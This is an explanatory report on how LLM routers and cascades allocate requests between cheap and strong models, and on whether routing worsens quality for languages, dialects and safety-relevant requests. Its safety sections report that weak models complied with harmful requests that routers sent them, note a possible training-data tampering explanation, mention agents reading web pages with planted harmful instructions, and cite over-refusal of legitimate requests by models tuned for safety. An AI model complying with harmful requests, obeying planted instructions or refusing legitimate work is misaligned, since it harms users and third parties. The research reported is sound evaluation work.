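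Such overpayment is possible only where models of different prices do equally well, or nearly so. That was the case for 93% to 97% of requests on three of the four benchmarks in the study, and for 14% on the fourth. To explain the routers' choices in these cases, the study split each score into two parts:

score of model i on request x = model i's mean score + request-specific part

The mean is the same for every request, and the request-specific part averages zero. The study then measured how often each part favoured the more expensive model when a cheaper one would have done about as well:

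| Type of router | Full score | Model's mean only | Request-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (predicts a quality score) | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0–49.4% |
| Nearest neighbours (averages results on similar requests) | 78.8% | 94.8% | 46.0–49.4% |
| Pairwise ranking (learns which model does better) | 81.6% | 92.6% | 46.0–49.4% |

The last column gives the range across the three types. A router with no preference would score 50%, so the preference for expensive models came from the mean. A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Random noise in the scores produced no preference, but adding a small bonus for more capable models raised the rate to between 68% and 79%. Shuffling those bonuses among the models returned the rate to about 50%.

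The figures near 50% come from cases where the models did about equally well. Even a good request-specific signal would not favour either model in those cases, so the figures do not show that the request-specific part is useless. The 97.6% is more informative, because it means that differences between requests rarely outweighed the regression router's general preference for the expensive model. The study found that regression routers pull their predictions for individual requests strongly towards each model's average. Nearest-neighbour routers preferred expensive models more strongly when they averaged over more neighbours.

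Classification routers, which learn to predict the best model directly, were much less biased towards expensive models. Which models they tend to choose depends on how developers label the training examples and break ties, and does not consistently follow price or ability.

The same weakness could favour the cheap model under a tight budget. This is an inference, since the study did not test bandits, and it documented overuse of strong models under loose budgets. With a cost penalty, a router chooses the strong model only if

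difference in means + request-specific difference > λ × difference in cost

When λ is close to 0, the router sends most requests to a strong model with the higher mean. As λ grows, the cost term outweighs the difference in means, and the router keeps a request on the strong model only if it predicts a large advantage specific to that request. If the router underestimates those advantages, it switches most requests to the cheap model at about the same λ, including those that need the strong one.

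In the three-slice example, if the router's estimate for safety-relevant requests moved only halfway from the overall average to their true difference of 0.38, the router would switch them at a λ of about 0.21 instead of 0.42. If the estimate moved only a tenth of the way, the router would switch them at about 0.04.

### Conditions for and against convergence

A bandit settles on the cheapest model when, for almost every request, no other model's estimated quality advantage exceeds λ times its extra cost. This is most likely when the models' average quality scores are close and the features do not separate the requests on which the models differ in quality. It is less likely when the cheapest model is clearly worse on ordinary requests, as Llama is when compared with Mistral.

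Whether a router settles on the cheapest model also depends on the type of limit it is given. A router that minimises cost subject to a minimum average quality sends every request to the cheapest model as soon as that model's average meets the minimum, as it does in the three-slice example. A router that maximises quality within a budget has no such reason to save more than the budget requires. At average costs, a budget of $0.0003 per request, which Taberner-Miller calls tight, could pay for Mistral on about 54% of requests, with Llama answering the rest. A looser budget of $0.0019 could pay for Gemini on about 9%, with Mistral answering the rest. Whether the router uses the more expensive model on the requests that need it still depends on its estimates.

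Starting estimates can also push a bandit towards the cheapest model. According to ParetoBandit's *API Reference*, the software starts by default with estimates from earlier data and gives them the weight of about 1,164 observations. Taberner-Miller tested bad starting estimates, with no budget limit, by swapping Llama's and Gemini's scores in that data so that the cheapest model started out rated best.

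When the swapped estimates were given the weight of 1,000 observations, the router's total quality shortfall was 37% larger than with no starting data. With a weight of 10, it was about the same. Estimates from mathematics questions alone, on which all three models did well, still led to better results than no starting data.

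## What have experiments on routed systems found?

Experiments have examined whether routers treat slices unequally, for example by escalating fewer requests in one language than in another, and whether this makes answers worse in the slices with fewer escalations. These are separate questions, because fewer escalations do not make answers worse if the cheap model would have answered those requests just as well.

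### One escalation budget for four languages

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* They simulated cascades with open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. In each family, a small model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) answered first, and escalated questions went to a larger model with 3 to 4 billion, which is still very small by commercial standards.

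The multiple-choice questions were in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and came from three benchmarks: Belebele (reading comprehension, 900 questions per language), MMLU-ProX-Lite (knowledge and reasoning, 658) and SIB-200 (topic classification, 204). Both models in each family answered every question, which gave 42,288 predictions, so the researchers could work out what any escalation rule would have achieved.

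They measured the small model's confidence as the gap in probability between its two highest-ranked answers. A global rule pooled the questions from all four languages and escalated the half with the lowest confidence. They compared this with an equal-quota rule, which escalated the half with the lowest confidence within each language.

| Benchmark | Family | Escalation gap between languages, global rule (points) | Accuracy in worst language, global rule (%) | Accuracy in worst language, equal quotas (%) |
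|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Qwen3 | 30.3 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| Belebele | Gemma 3 | 8.7 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| Belebele | Llama 3.2 | 25.8 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Qwen3 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Gemma 3 | 4.6 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Llama 3.2 | 10.5 | 18.1 | 17.8 |
| SIB-200 | Qwen3 | 25.5 | 80.4 | 79.4 |
| SIB-200 | Gemma 3 | 3.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| SIB-200 | Llama 3.2 | 3.9 | 68.6 | 68.6 |

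With Qwen3 on Belebele, the global rule escalated 28% of the English questions and 59% of the Hindi ones. This unequal treatment hardly showed in average accuracy, which was statistically indistinguishable from that of equal quotas in seven of the nine settings. The two exceptions were both with Qwen3, where the global rule scored 0.69 points higher on Belebele and 0.38 points lower on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

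However, accuracy in the worst-served language was the same or higher under the global rule in eight of the nine settings, and 0.15 points lower in the ninth. English, in which the models usually do best, lost escalations most often. Averaged over the nine settings, the global rule escalated 44% of English questions, and English accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 62.5% under equal quotas. The other three languages gained between 0.3 and 0.6 points. Hossen and colleagues tested significance on the average across languages, so these changes in single languages could be due to chance.

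Fewer escalations can also be the right choice. On Belebele, the larger Qwen3 model beats the smaller one by 16 points in English and by 27 to 30 points in the other languages, so it makes sense to spend less of the budget on English. The larger Llama 3.2 model has a bigger lead in English (36 points) than in the other languages (23 to 24 points), yet the global rule escalated English least (42%) and Bangla most (68%). The rule's average accuracy was still only 0.33 points below that of equal quotas, a difference within the noise.

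Each language made up a quarter of the questions in this experiment. In a product with mostly English traffic, a loss in Urdu would barely move the average. A live cascade also cannot rank a whole batch of questions before escalating any of them, so it would need a fixed confidence threshold, and its escalation rates could differ from those measured here.

### Why confident errors defeat escalation

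Escalation improves an answer only when the small model is wrong and the larger one is right. Hossen and colleagues measured how well low confidence identifies such questions using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question of this kind has lower confidence than a randomly chosen other question. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over the three families, the AUC was 0.705 on SIB-200, 0.612 on Belebele and 0.510 on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

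The score on MMLU-ProX-Lite is so low because the small models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. In the most confident fifth of each model's answers, 63% of Qwen3's were wrong, 77% of Gemma 3's and 86% of Llama 3.2's. Llama's error rate over all its answers was 85%, so its confidence was no use in predicting whether it was right. The larger models would have corrected 16% to 22% of these confident errors, but a rule that escalates only the questions answered with the least confidence leaves these errors with the small model.

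Escalating doubtful answers can also waste money. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, both models failed on 64% to 67% of the questions, so the larger model could not help with most of what it received. On SIB-200, both failed on only 11% to 12%.

As a result, escalating by confidence was little better than escalating at random on MMLU-ProX-Lite. With half the questions escalated, it beat random escalation significantly only for Llama 3.2, by 1.1 points. Accuracy across the families was 20% to 25%. A perfect choice of which questions to escalate would have raised it to 33% to 36%. On the other two benchmarks, escalating by confidence beat escalating at random by 1.4 to 5.6 points.

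A cascade therefore protects quality on a rare slice only if the cheap model tends to have low confidence in its wrong answers there. Hossen and colleagues caution that results may differ for larger models, free-form answers and other measures of confidence.

### Learners' English and a router that counts words

Some routers use the length of the request, a cruder signal than confidence, on the assumption that short requests are easy. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) tested whether this disadvantages people who write non-standard English. The test router had three tiers, with cut-offs that divided a reference set of standard English texts into thirds by length.

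Koul ran it on 37,704 sentences by learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. In 1,272 pairs the learner's version went to a weaker tier than the correction, and in 474 it went to a stronger one. Learners tend to leave out articles and prepositions, which makes their sentences shorter. The imbalance is statistically clear, but in 95% of pairs both versions went to the same tier.

The direction also depends on which signal the router uses. Koul tried two readability formulas and a measure of grammatical complexity, and all three sent the learners' versions to a stronger tier more often than to a weaker one. With the Flesch-Kincaid formula, for example, 2,194 moved up and 1,147 moved down, because errors and missing punctuation made the sentences look more complex.

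These counts measure only unequal treatment, because no model produced any answers. To test the effect on answers, Koul used software to rewrite 279 short factual questions in African American English and Indian English. The three tiers were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus. The length rule again moved more of the rewritten questions to a lower tier than to a higher one. For African American English, 68 moved down and 42 moved up, and for Indian English, 101 moved down and 34 moved up.

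Yet the routing caused no significant loss of accuracy:

| Variety | Accuracy at the tier the router chose | Accuracy at the tier chosen for the standard wording | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.430 | 0.423 | 0.80 |
| Indian English | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.87 |

This null result deserves as much weight as the unequal routing. The experiment tested the second claim directly by comparing the same question at the tier it received and at the tier it would otherwise have received. The gap between models was also large enough for harm to appear, since Claude Opus answered 60% of the standard questions correctly and the smallest model 20%. Koul suggests that, because the questions were so short and so similar in length, the ones the router moved were not those where a stronger model would have helped.

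The result does not rule out a modest loss. Koul says the comparison covers only the questions that moved down, but the accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers only if they cover all 279. In that case, each difference is two questions. Judging by the p-values, the data are still compatible with a true loss of about 2 percentage points for African American English, or about 5 for Indian English. A test on longer and more varied requests could also give a different result.

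Koul did find a large difference in quality, but it came from the models. Claude Opus answered 60.2% of the questions correctly in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English. The smallest model got few right in any variety, and its gaps were under 2 points. Sending every question to Claude Opus would improve the answers for all three groups but widen the gaps between them. An operator who sees worse answers for one group cannot tell whether the router is at fault without checking how each model does on that group's requests.

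The rewritten questions followed fixed rules, so they may differ from what people write. Koul also used Claude Opus to check that the rewriting preserved each question's meaning, although Koul describes the checker as separate from the routed models.

### Equal averages, different categories

Router benchmarks cover more kinds of request. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RouterArena*, tested 12 routers on about 8,400 questions, which they sorted by difficulty according to how many of 42 models answered correctly. A question counted as hard if at most four did, and as easy if at least 20 did. Five of the routers finished within 1.2 points of each other:

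| Router | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (Microsoft) | 68.1% | 93.3% | 59.5% | 17.9% | $0.54 |
| NotDiamond | 68.0% | 92.5% | 61.9% | 15.1% | $9.34 |
| vLLM-SR | 67.3% | 95.3% | 57.9% | 8.7% | $1.67 |
| CARROT | 67.2% | 95.0% | 58.0% | 9.0% | $2.06 |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | 95.9% | 56.8% | 7.1% | $0.15 |

Microsoft's router answered hard questions correctly two and a half times as often as MIRT-BERT, but MIRT-BERT made up most of the difference on easy questions, so the overall score does not show this gap. However, the routers chose among different models. The tested version of Microsoft's router could use OpenAI's GPT-5 family, while CARROT chose from older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The differences on hard questions may come more from the available models than from the routing.

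Lu and colleagues also found that wording alone can change a router's choice of model. When they heavily reworded or garbled 420 questions, Microsoft's router kept its original choice for 54% of them and vLLM-SR for 35%. They did not report whether the routers tended to switch to weaker models, so this is not evidence of a disadvantage like the one in Koul's pairs.

*LLMRouterBench* gives a fairer comparison, because most of its routers draw on a common set of recorded answers. Three routers tied at an average of 59.7%:

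| Router | GPQA (graduate-level science) | ArenaHard (open-ended instructions) | τ²-Bench (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | 84.8% | 47.1% |
| GraphRouter, balanced setting | 58.7% | 84.6% | 48.3% |
| Avengers-Pro, cost-saving setting | 77.0% | 69.7% | 44.8% |

Avengers-Pro groups similar requests into 64 clusters and chooses a model for each cluster from past results. An operator who switched to it from FrugalGPT would get the same average score and pay about four-fifths less, but scores would rise by 17 points on the science questions and fall by 15 on open-ended instructions. Replacing Avengers-Pro with either FrugalGPT or GraphRouter's balanced setting would leave the average unchanged but lower the science score by about 18 points.

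At a setting that gives quality more weight, Avengers-Pro averaged 66.2% on the benchmark, slightly above the 66.0% from using GPT-5 for everything, and cost 30% less. But its success rate on tool use was 65.0%, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5. It scored 33.1% on SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, against GPT-5's 16.7%, and in the average this large gain offset its losses on tool use and in other categories.

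These results show the same pattern in real data as the three-slice example, but the evidence for the loss on tool use is thin. Each test split contained 30% of the tasks, or about 83 for tool use, so 4.5 points amounts to about four tasks. The science splits were also small, at about 60 questions each, but a gap of 17 or 18 points is harder to attribute to chance. LLMRouterBench has no safety category, so these results cannot show whether routing improves or worsens responses to safety-relevant requests.

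Scores can also change when a test is repeated. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.37% of the scores for 4,116 model-question pairs changed in a second, identical run.

The same paper also has a result that favours routing. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task answered 262 of 294 questions correctly at $3.33 per run, while the best single model answered 245 at $7.69. Routing by task type can therefore save money and improve the average score.

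### Hard and unfamiliar requests

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that the model a router picked was wrong 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard questions, which only a few models answered correctly, as on easy ones. Hard questions were a minority of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the accuracy that routers lost compared with an ideal router.

Part of that ratio follows from the definition, because a wrong choice is more likely when few models are right. A more informative result is that the routers chose each model about as often on hard questions as on the whole set. They had learned which models are good in general but were poor at predicting which would succeed on a particular hard question.

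The comparison with an ideal router also exaggerates what better routing could recover. Models sometimes get a question right by luck, and the ideal router benefits from that luck because it picks a model after the answers have been scored. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimate that this inflates the ideal router's accuracy by up to 8.7%. Most of them work for Martian, a company that sells a router.

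*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports that commercial routers are also prone to "difficulty blindness". As a test, the researchers built a two-model router that avoided this and the other faults they had identified, but its performance was still within noise of random routing. A router can therefore ignore difficulty even when nobody knows how to make it measurably better.

A router may perform worse on types of question that are missing from its training data. *LLM Router* (2026) describes an experiment with six routers trained only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions. On 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences, their accuracy was 0.4 to 5.7 points lower than that of the same routers trained on a full mix of subjects. Four of the six lost less than 1.3 points, so the size of the loss depended heavily on the router's design. The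 available models were the same and only the router's training differed, so this experiment connects routing decisions to worse answers.

### What compressed models add

Research on compression had already found that average accuracy can stay stable while results on individual inputs change. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied image classifiers whose overall accuracy barely changed after compression, although much of the loss was concentrated in a small set of unusual images. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024) found a similar effect in compressed language models, whose accuracy could stay almost the same while some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

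In the 2026 work by Kübler and colleagues, the score dropped by 0.29 points, while results changed on 4.2% of questions. That works out at roughly 450 questions newly wrong and 390 newly right, which largely cancel out in the average.

Two separate models can differ far more than a model and its compressed copy. In Hossen and colleagues' data for MMLU-ProX-Lite, only the larger Qwen3 model was right on 15.4% of questions, and only the smaller one was right on another 6.9%. Their results differed on 22% of questions, although their accuracy differed by only 8.5 points. When a router replaces a strong model with a cheap one, gains and losses can cancel at least as much as they do when a model is compressed.

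The analogy with compression is limited because a compressed model answers every request, whereas a router can keep some requests on the strong model. A good router could therefore avoid losses that compression would impose. The evidence on compression also does not consistently show that rare requests lose the most quality, as Wu and colleagues' result on well-known subjects shows.

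## Is safety-relevant behaviour at greater risk than the rest?

The safety-relevant behaviours here are declining to help someone do harm, responding well to a person in crisis, protecting private data, and admitting uncertainty about medical or legal questions. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another.

A router might damage safety-relevant behaviour more than, say, the quality of translations for three reasons. The requests that call for it are rare, some of them look easy, and the score that the router maximises may fail to measure the behaviour or may favour an answer that the model should have withheld. Even so, users lose out only if the cheap model handles these requests worse than the strong one.

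### How rare the requests are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. About 0.03% suggest unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The invented safety slice in earlier sections makes up 0.5% of requests, ten times the largest of these shares.

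An operator sampling at random would have to read about 30,000 messages to find 15 with signs of suicidal thoughts, and about 150,000 to find 15 with signs of psychosis or mania. This rarity is also a problem for a bandit. The memory of Taberner-Miller's router covers only about 333 recent requests, so if one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts, each example has usually lost most of its weight before the next one arrives.

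Automatic detection helps only partly. OpenAI compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. To catch a useful share of the sensitive conversations, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms.

These difficulties affect any rare slice, including a language that few users speak, so they don't single out safety.

### Requests that look easy

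A question about a drug dose or a blunt request for help with a crime can be one short sentence. A router that estimates difficulty from the wording might rate both as easy and send them to a cheap model.

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested where routers send such requests. Their DSC benchmark (the letters stand for diverse, simple and categorized) has 3,087 prompts in six categories:

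| Category | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Coding | 540 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode, 50 very simple tasks, and requests from real chats |
| Mathematics | 1,000 short word problems, 50 one-step sums, and harder questions |
| Translation | 149 requests from real chats |
| Factual questions | 200 simple questions |
| Human instructions | Writing, summarising, role-play and similar tasks |
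| Privacy and safety | 200 prompts containing personal information and 50 harmful requests |

Many of the prompts are deliberately easy, so that the weak model can answer them as well as the strong one. A router that detected difficulty would send those to the weak model.

The researchers tested three open versions of RouteLLM, the router trained largely on people's votes between two answers. One uses matrix factorisation, a method common in film recommendations, one uses the small language model BERT, and one uses Llama 3 8B. They also tested two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock platform. One chooses between a small and a large Llama model, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of prompts each router sent to its strong model:

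| Router | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple sums | Translation | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| BERT | 100 | 98 | 93.8 | 45 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 55 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 24 | 70 | 65.3 | 75 | 69.3 |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 7 | 64 | 79.5 | 70 | 10 |
| Random choice | 51 | 50 | 48.9 | 55 | 50 |

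Three of the five routers sent at least 90% of the harmful requests to the weaker model. With only 50 requests, the figures are imprecise, but chance cannot explain a router sending just 4% to the stronger model, because the margin of error extends only to about 14%. The Llama-based router's 48% is no different from what tossing a coin would produce. The 69.3% figure cannot be a share of 50 requests, so it must be based on a different count or contain an error. A chart in the paper also gives 2% for the matrix-factorisation router instead of 4%.

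The routing mattered because the two models responded very differently to harmful requests. In the main safety test, the strong model was GPT-4o and the weak one was Mistral-7B, an early open model. According to an AI judge, Mistral-7B complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused every one that was stated plainly. For those plainly stated requests, using the matrix-factorisation router instead of GPT-4o alone would therefore have raised the compliance rate from zero to about 96%. GPT-4o did comply with 60% of the requests in the most effectively disguised set.

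The evidence for the commercial routers is weaker. Kassem and colleagues measured which models received the harmful requests, but not how the Llama and Claude models answered them. If Claude 3 Haiku refuses such requests as reliably as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, routing 90% of them to Haiku does no harm.

These results do not show that harmful requests went to weak models because they looked easy. The three open routers judged difficulty badly, sending nearly all the simple sums to GPT-4o. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers relied on the topic. When the researchers added mathematical or programming terms to prompts about other subjects, the router switched to the strong model 98% of the time.

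Of the 48 harmful requests that the matrix-factorisation router sent to the weak model, 45 closely resembled prompts in the router's training data. Kassem and colleagues suggest this could be a sign of tampering. A simpler explanation, which they did not test, is that voters in that data had preferred a weak model's compliance to a strong model's refusal.

The privacy results were reassuring, as the router sent slightly more than half of the 200 prompts containing personal information to the strong model. The prompts covered finance, health, job and visa applications, and quoted emails. This test, too, checked only which model the router chose, not whether either model protected the information.

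### When the score favours the wrong answer

A person who asks for something dangerous may prefer an answer to a refusal, and a router trained on preferences can learn from that preference. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists three signals that ChatGPT's router learns from: when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. The list may be incomplete, but none of the three directly measures whether a model was right to refuse.

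AI judges can have the same gap. In Taberner-Miller's experiments, following instructions made up 30% of the judge's score. A well-argued refusal that got no credit for following instructions would score at most 0.7, while a clear but harmful answer could score 1.

A score that counts compliance as success would reverse the comparison in the three-slice example. If every safety-relevant request were one a model should decline, the strong model, which declines 98% of them, would score 0.02 on that slice and the cheap model 0.40. The cheap model's overall average would then be 0.0022 higher than the strong model's, instead of 0.00165 lower. A router that could identify the slice perfectly would send all of it to the cheap model even at a cost weight of zero, so neither better features nor a larger budget would help.

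Scores can also misjudge models that admit uncertainty. OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking (slower reasoning model) | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-5 main (fast model) | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5 Thinking nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |

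The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two, and presumably consists of questions the model declined to answer. GPT-5 Thinking answers far more questions correctly than its mini version. But if each correct answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts more than about 2.4, the mini version scores higher. The mini version also outscores the fast model once the penalty reaches about 1.1 points. These are general knowledge questions, so the same models could behave differently on medical or legal questions.

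A router may do badly on safety even when the score measures it. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 38,869 queries. About half were ordinary questions, scored on whether the answer was correct or useful. The other half were what they call security queries, scored on behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, keeping personal information private or avoiding stereotypes. Each router chose among 12 open models with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, and some could also limit the answer's length.

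Their own router, SCRouter, predicts the two kinds of quality separately and estimates how likely each query is to be a security one. The researchers also retrained several existing routers, which predict a single kind of quality. In the table, 0 means no better than random choice and 100 means as good as an ideal router:

| Router | Ordinary, familiar sources | Security, familiar sources | Ordinary, new sources | Security, new sources |
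|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter (largest version) | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear version) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT (nearest neighbours) | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| NIRT | 32.8 | 17.1 | 26.9 | −14.3 |

On queries from new sources, R2-Router kept much of its advantage for ordinary questions but lost nearly all of it for security questions. When Zhang and colleagues merged SCRouter's two quality predictors into one, its overall result fell from 60.9 to 49.9. They explain that a single predictor tends to fit the more common ordinary queries. But security queries made up 49% of this benchmark. If they made up only 0.5% of the training data, training a single predictor would give them even less weight.

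The security category is broad, and includes a fairness test that involves predicting people's incomes correctly. The same researchers designed the benchmark and the winning router. Still, this is the most direct evidence that routers can do worse on safety-relevant requests than on others, even when the score rewards the right behaviour.

### Are cheaper models less safe?

ChatGPT's router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI tested how well each resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. An update on 3 October 2025 changed the fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives its new results. The table shows the percentage of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules:

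| Type of harmful prompt | GPT-5 Thinking, August | Fast model, August | Fast model, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 99.5 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| Violence | 99.9 | 94.8 | 96.8 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 99.9 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Sexual content | 99.5 | 96.7 | 96.9 |

On prompts about non-violent crime, the fast model gave unsafe answers 13 times as often as GPT-5 Thinking in August (6.6% compared with 0.5%). The October version improved, but still gave unsafe answers more often than GPT-5 Thinking. The two models differ in how much they reason before answering as well as in cost, so the gap may not be due to size.

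On another test, a small reasoning model did at least as well as the larger model in the same family. OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Thinking mini difficult prompts about biological weapons. On prompts written by specialists, mini answered safely 93.6% of the time and the larger model 92.1%. On prompts resembling real traffic, the figures were 96.8% and 95.7%. The differences are small, and the test does not count refusals of legitimate questions, so mini may have scored higher because it refused more readily or had less knowledge of the subject.

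Alignment does not consistently rise or fall with size or capability among Anthropic's models either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that this small model had a significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than recent models from its more capable Opus and Mythos classes. Both results come from Anthropic's own assessments, which cover much more than how a model answers people in need of help.

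An 8-billion-parameter model that Cisco had specialised for security work ranked first on security queries among the 12 open models that Zhang and colleagues compared, but ninth on ordinary questions. Qwen3.5-27B, more than three times as large, ranked fourth on ordinary questions and ninth on security. Declining a clearly harmful request may not take much ability. One 30-billion-parameter model's security scores peaked when its answers were limited to 120 tokens, but it needed about 4,000 for ordinary questions.

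A model can also score well on harm by refusing too much. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compared 44 models and found that the one with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in cybersecurity tests, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. An operator who routes by harm scores alone could therefore choose a model that refuses legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about an overdose.

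Training can change a model's safety without making it larger. OpenAI reports that the fast GPT-5 model's score on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27.3% to 92.6% between August and October 2025. The company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the gain in typical conversations would be smaller. Over the same period, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44%. A router that ranked models by factual accuracy would have placed the safer version slightly below the earlier one.

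These results do not support a general rule that cheap models are less safe. An operator has to compare the models in the router's pool on each kind of behaviour, and repeat the comparison when a model changes.

### Sending sensitive conversations to a stronger model

A router can also choose the stronger model when it detects signs of danger. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, including those in which it detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's stated reason was that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

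By late September, the company was testing the system. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an explanation by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The router chose a model separately for each message, so a conversation could move to another model and back. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is broader than the acute distress specified in the original announcement.

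OpenAI changed the destination within weeks. On 3 October, its *ChatGPT release notes* announced that the updated GPT-5 Instant now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations, and that the router would send them to Instant for quicker answers. The notes include no figures, and the results in OpenAI's addendum compare the old and new versions of Instant but leave out GPT-5 Thinking, so neither source confirms that the two models were equal. If they were, moving these conversations to the faster model did not reduce the quality of the answers.

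OpenAI has not published a measurement of the routing's effect alone. In late October, it estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common in sensitive conversations. That estimate compares periods before and after the model update, and the company had added other safeguards in the meantime.

A comparison with GPT-4o, an older model that some users still chose, comes closer to measuring the benefit of a switch. Clinicians judged answers to difficult conversations, and OpenAI reports how many fewer undesirable answers the new GPT-5 model gave than GPT-4o:

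| Type of conversation | Answers reviewed | Reduction in undesirable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

This suggests that moving such a conversation from GPT-4o to the new model would often improve the answer. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and they were judging selected hard cases, so the benefit in ordinary use could differ.

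Users objected to the switching. Turley responded to "strong reactions" concerning GPT-4o by explaining why the model could change mid-chat and how long the change lasted. The system could override a user's deliberate choice of model, and Turley said it would identify the active model only when asked.

False alarms would make this worse. Zhang and colleagues trained a small detector that caught 99.6% of security queries from familiar sources. On new sources, it caught 74.2% and wrongly flagged 13.3% of ordinary queries. At the new-source rates, with the traffic in the three-slice example, sending flagged requests to the strong model and the rest to the cheap one would reduce safety failures from 200 a day to about 59. This would cost about 4.3 times as much as using the cheap model alone, or a sixth as much as using the strong model alone. However, about 97% of the flagged requests would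 be ordinary ones.

The operator must also know which model is safer for the requests being routed. Bhatti and Vaddina tested this with pairs of models from their pool of 44. From each pair, they chose the model that was safer on some categories of harmful request, then measured it on a category they had left out. The chosen model gave harmful answers to 23.0% of requests on average. A router that chose a model for each request reduced this only to 22.3%, and in most cases it used the same model for every request. Choosing the safer model for each left-out category with hindsight would have reduced it to 18.7%.

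Routing can do even less to prevent harm when the danger appears after the router has chosen a model. An AI agent may start with a harmless request and then read a web page or file containing harmful instructions. Bhatti and Vaddina found that, on a benchmark of such tasks, even a perfect router that had to choose a model at the start would have lowered the rate of harm by at most two percentage points.

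## Has this happened in deployed products?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed changes or faults that gave some users worse answers. In two episodes at Anthropic, users complained for weeks before the company found all the causes. None of these is a documented case of a bandit settling on the cheapest model, though some resemble it more than others.

### ChatGPT's router at launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It also keeps learning from the three signals listed in the previous section, which do not include cost. OpenAI did not describe the learning rule or the objective, so readers cannot tell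 whether the router is a bandit or how much weight it gives to cost.

One public rule has an obvious link to cost. Once users reach their usage limit, smaller "mini" versions of the models answer their remaining requests. Like the price ceiling in Taberner-Miller's router, this rule depends on earlier use, not on how hard the next request is. GPT-5 Thinking mini got less than half as many SimpleQA questions right as GPT-5 Thinking, so a user who reaches the limit just before asking a difficult factual question is much less likely to get a correct answer.

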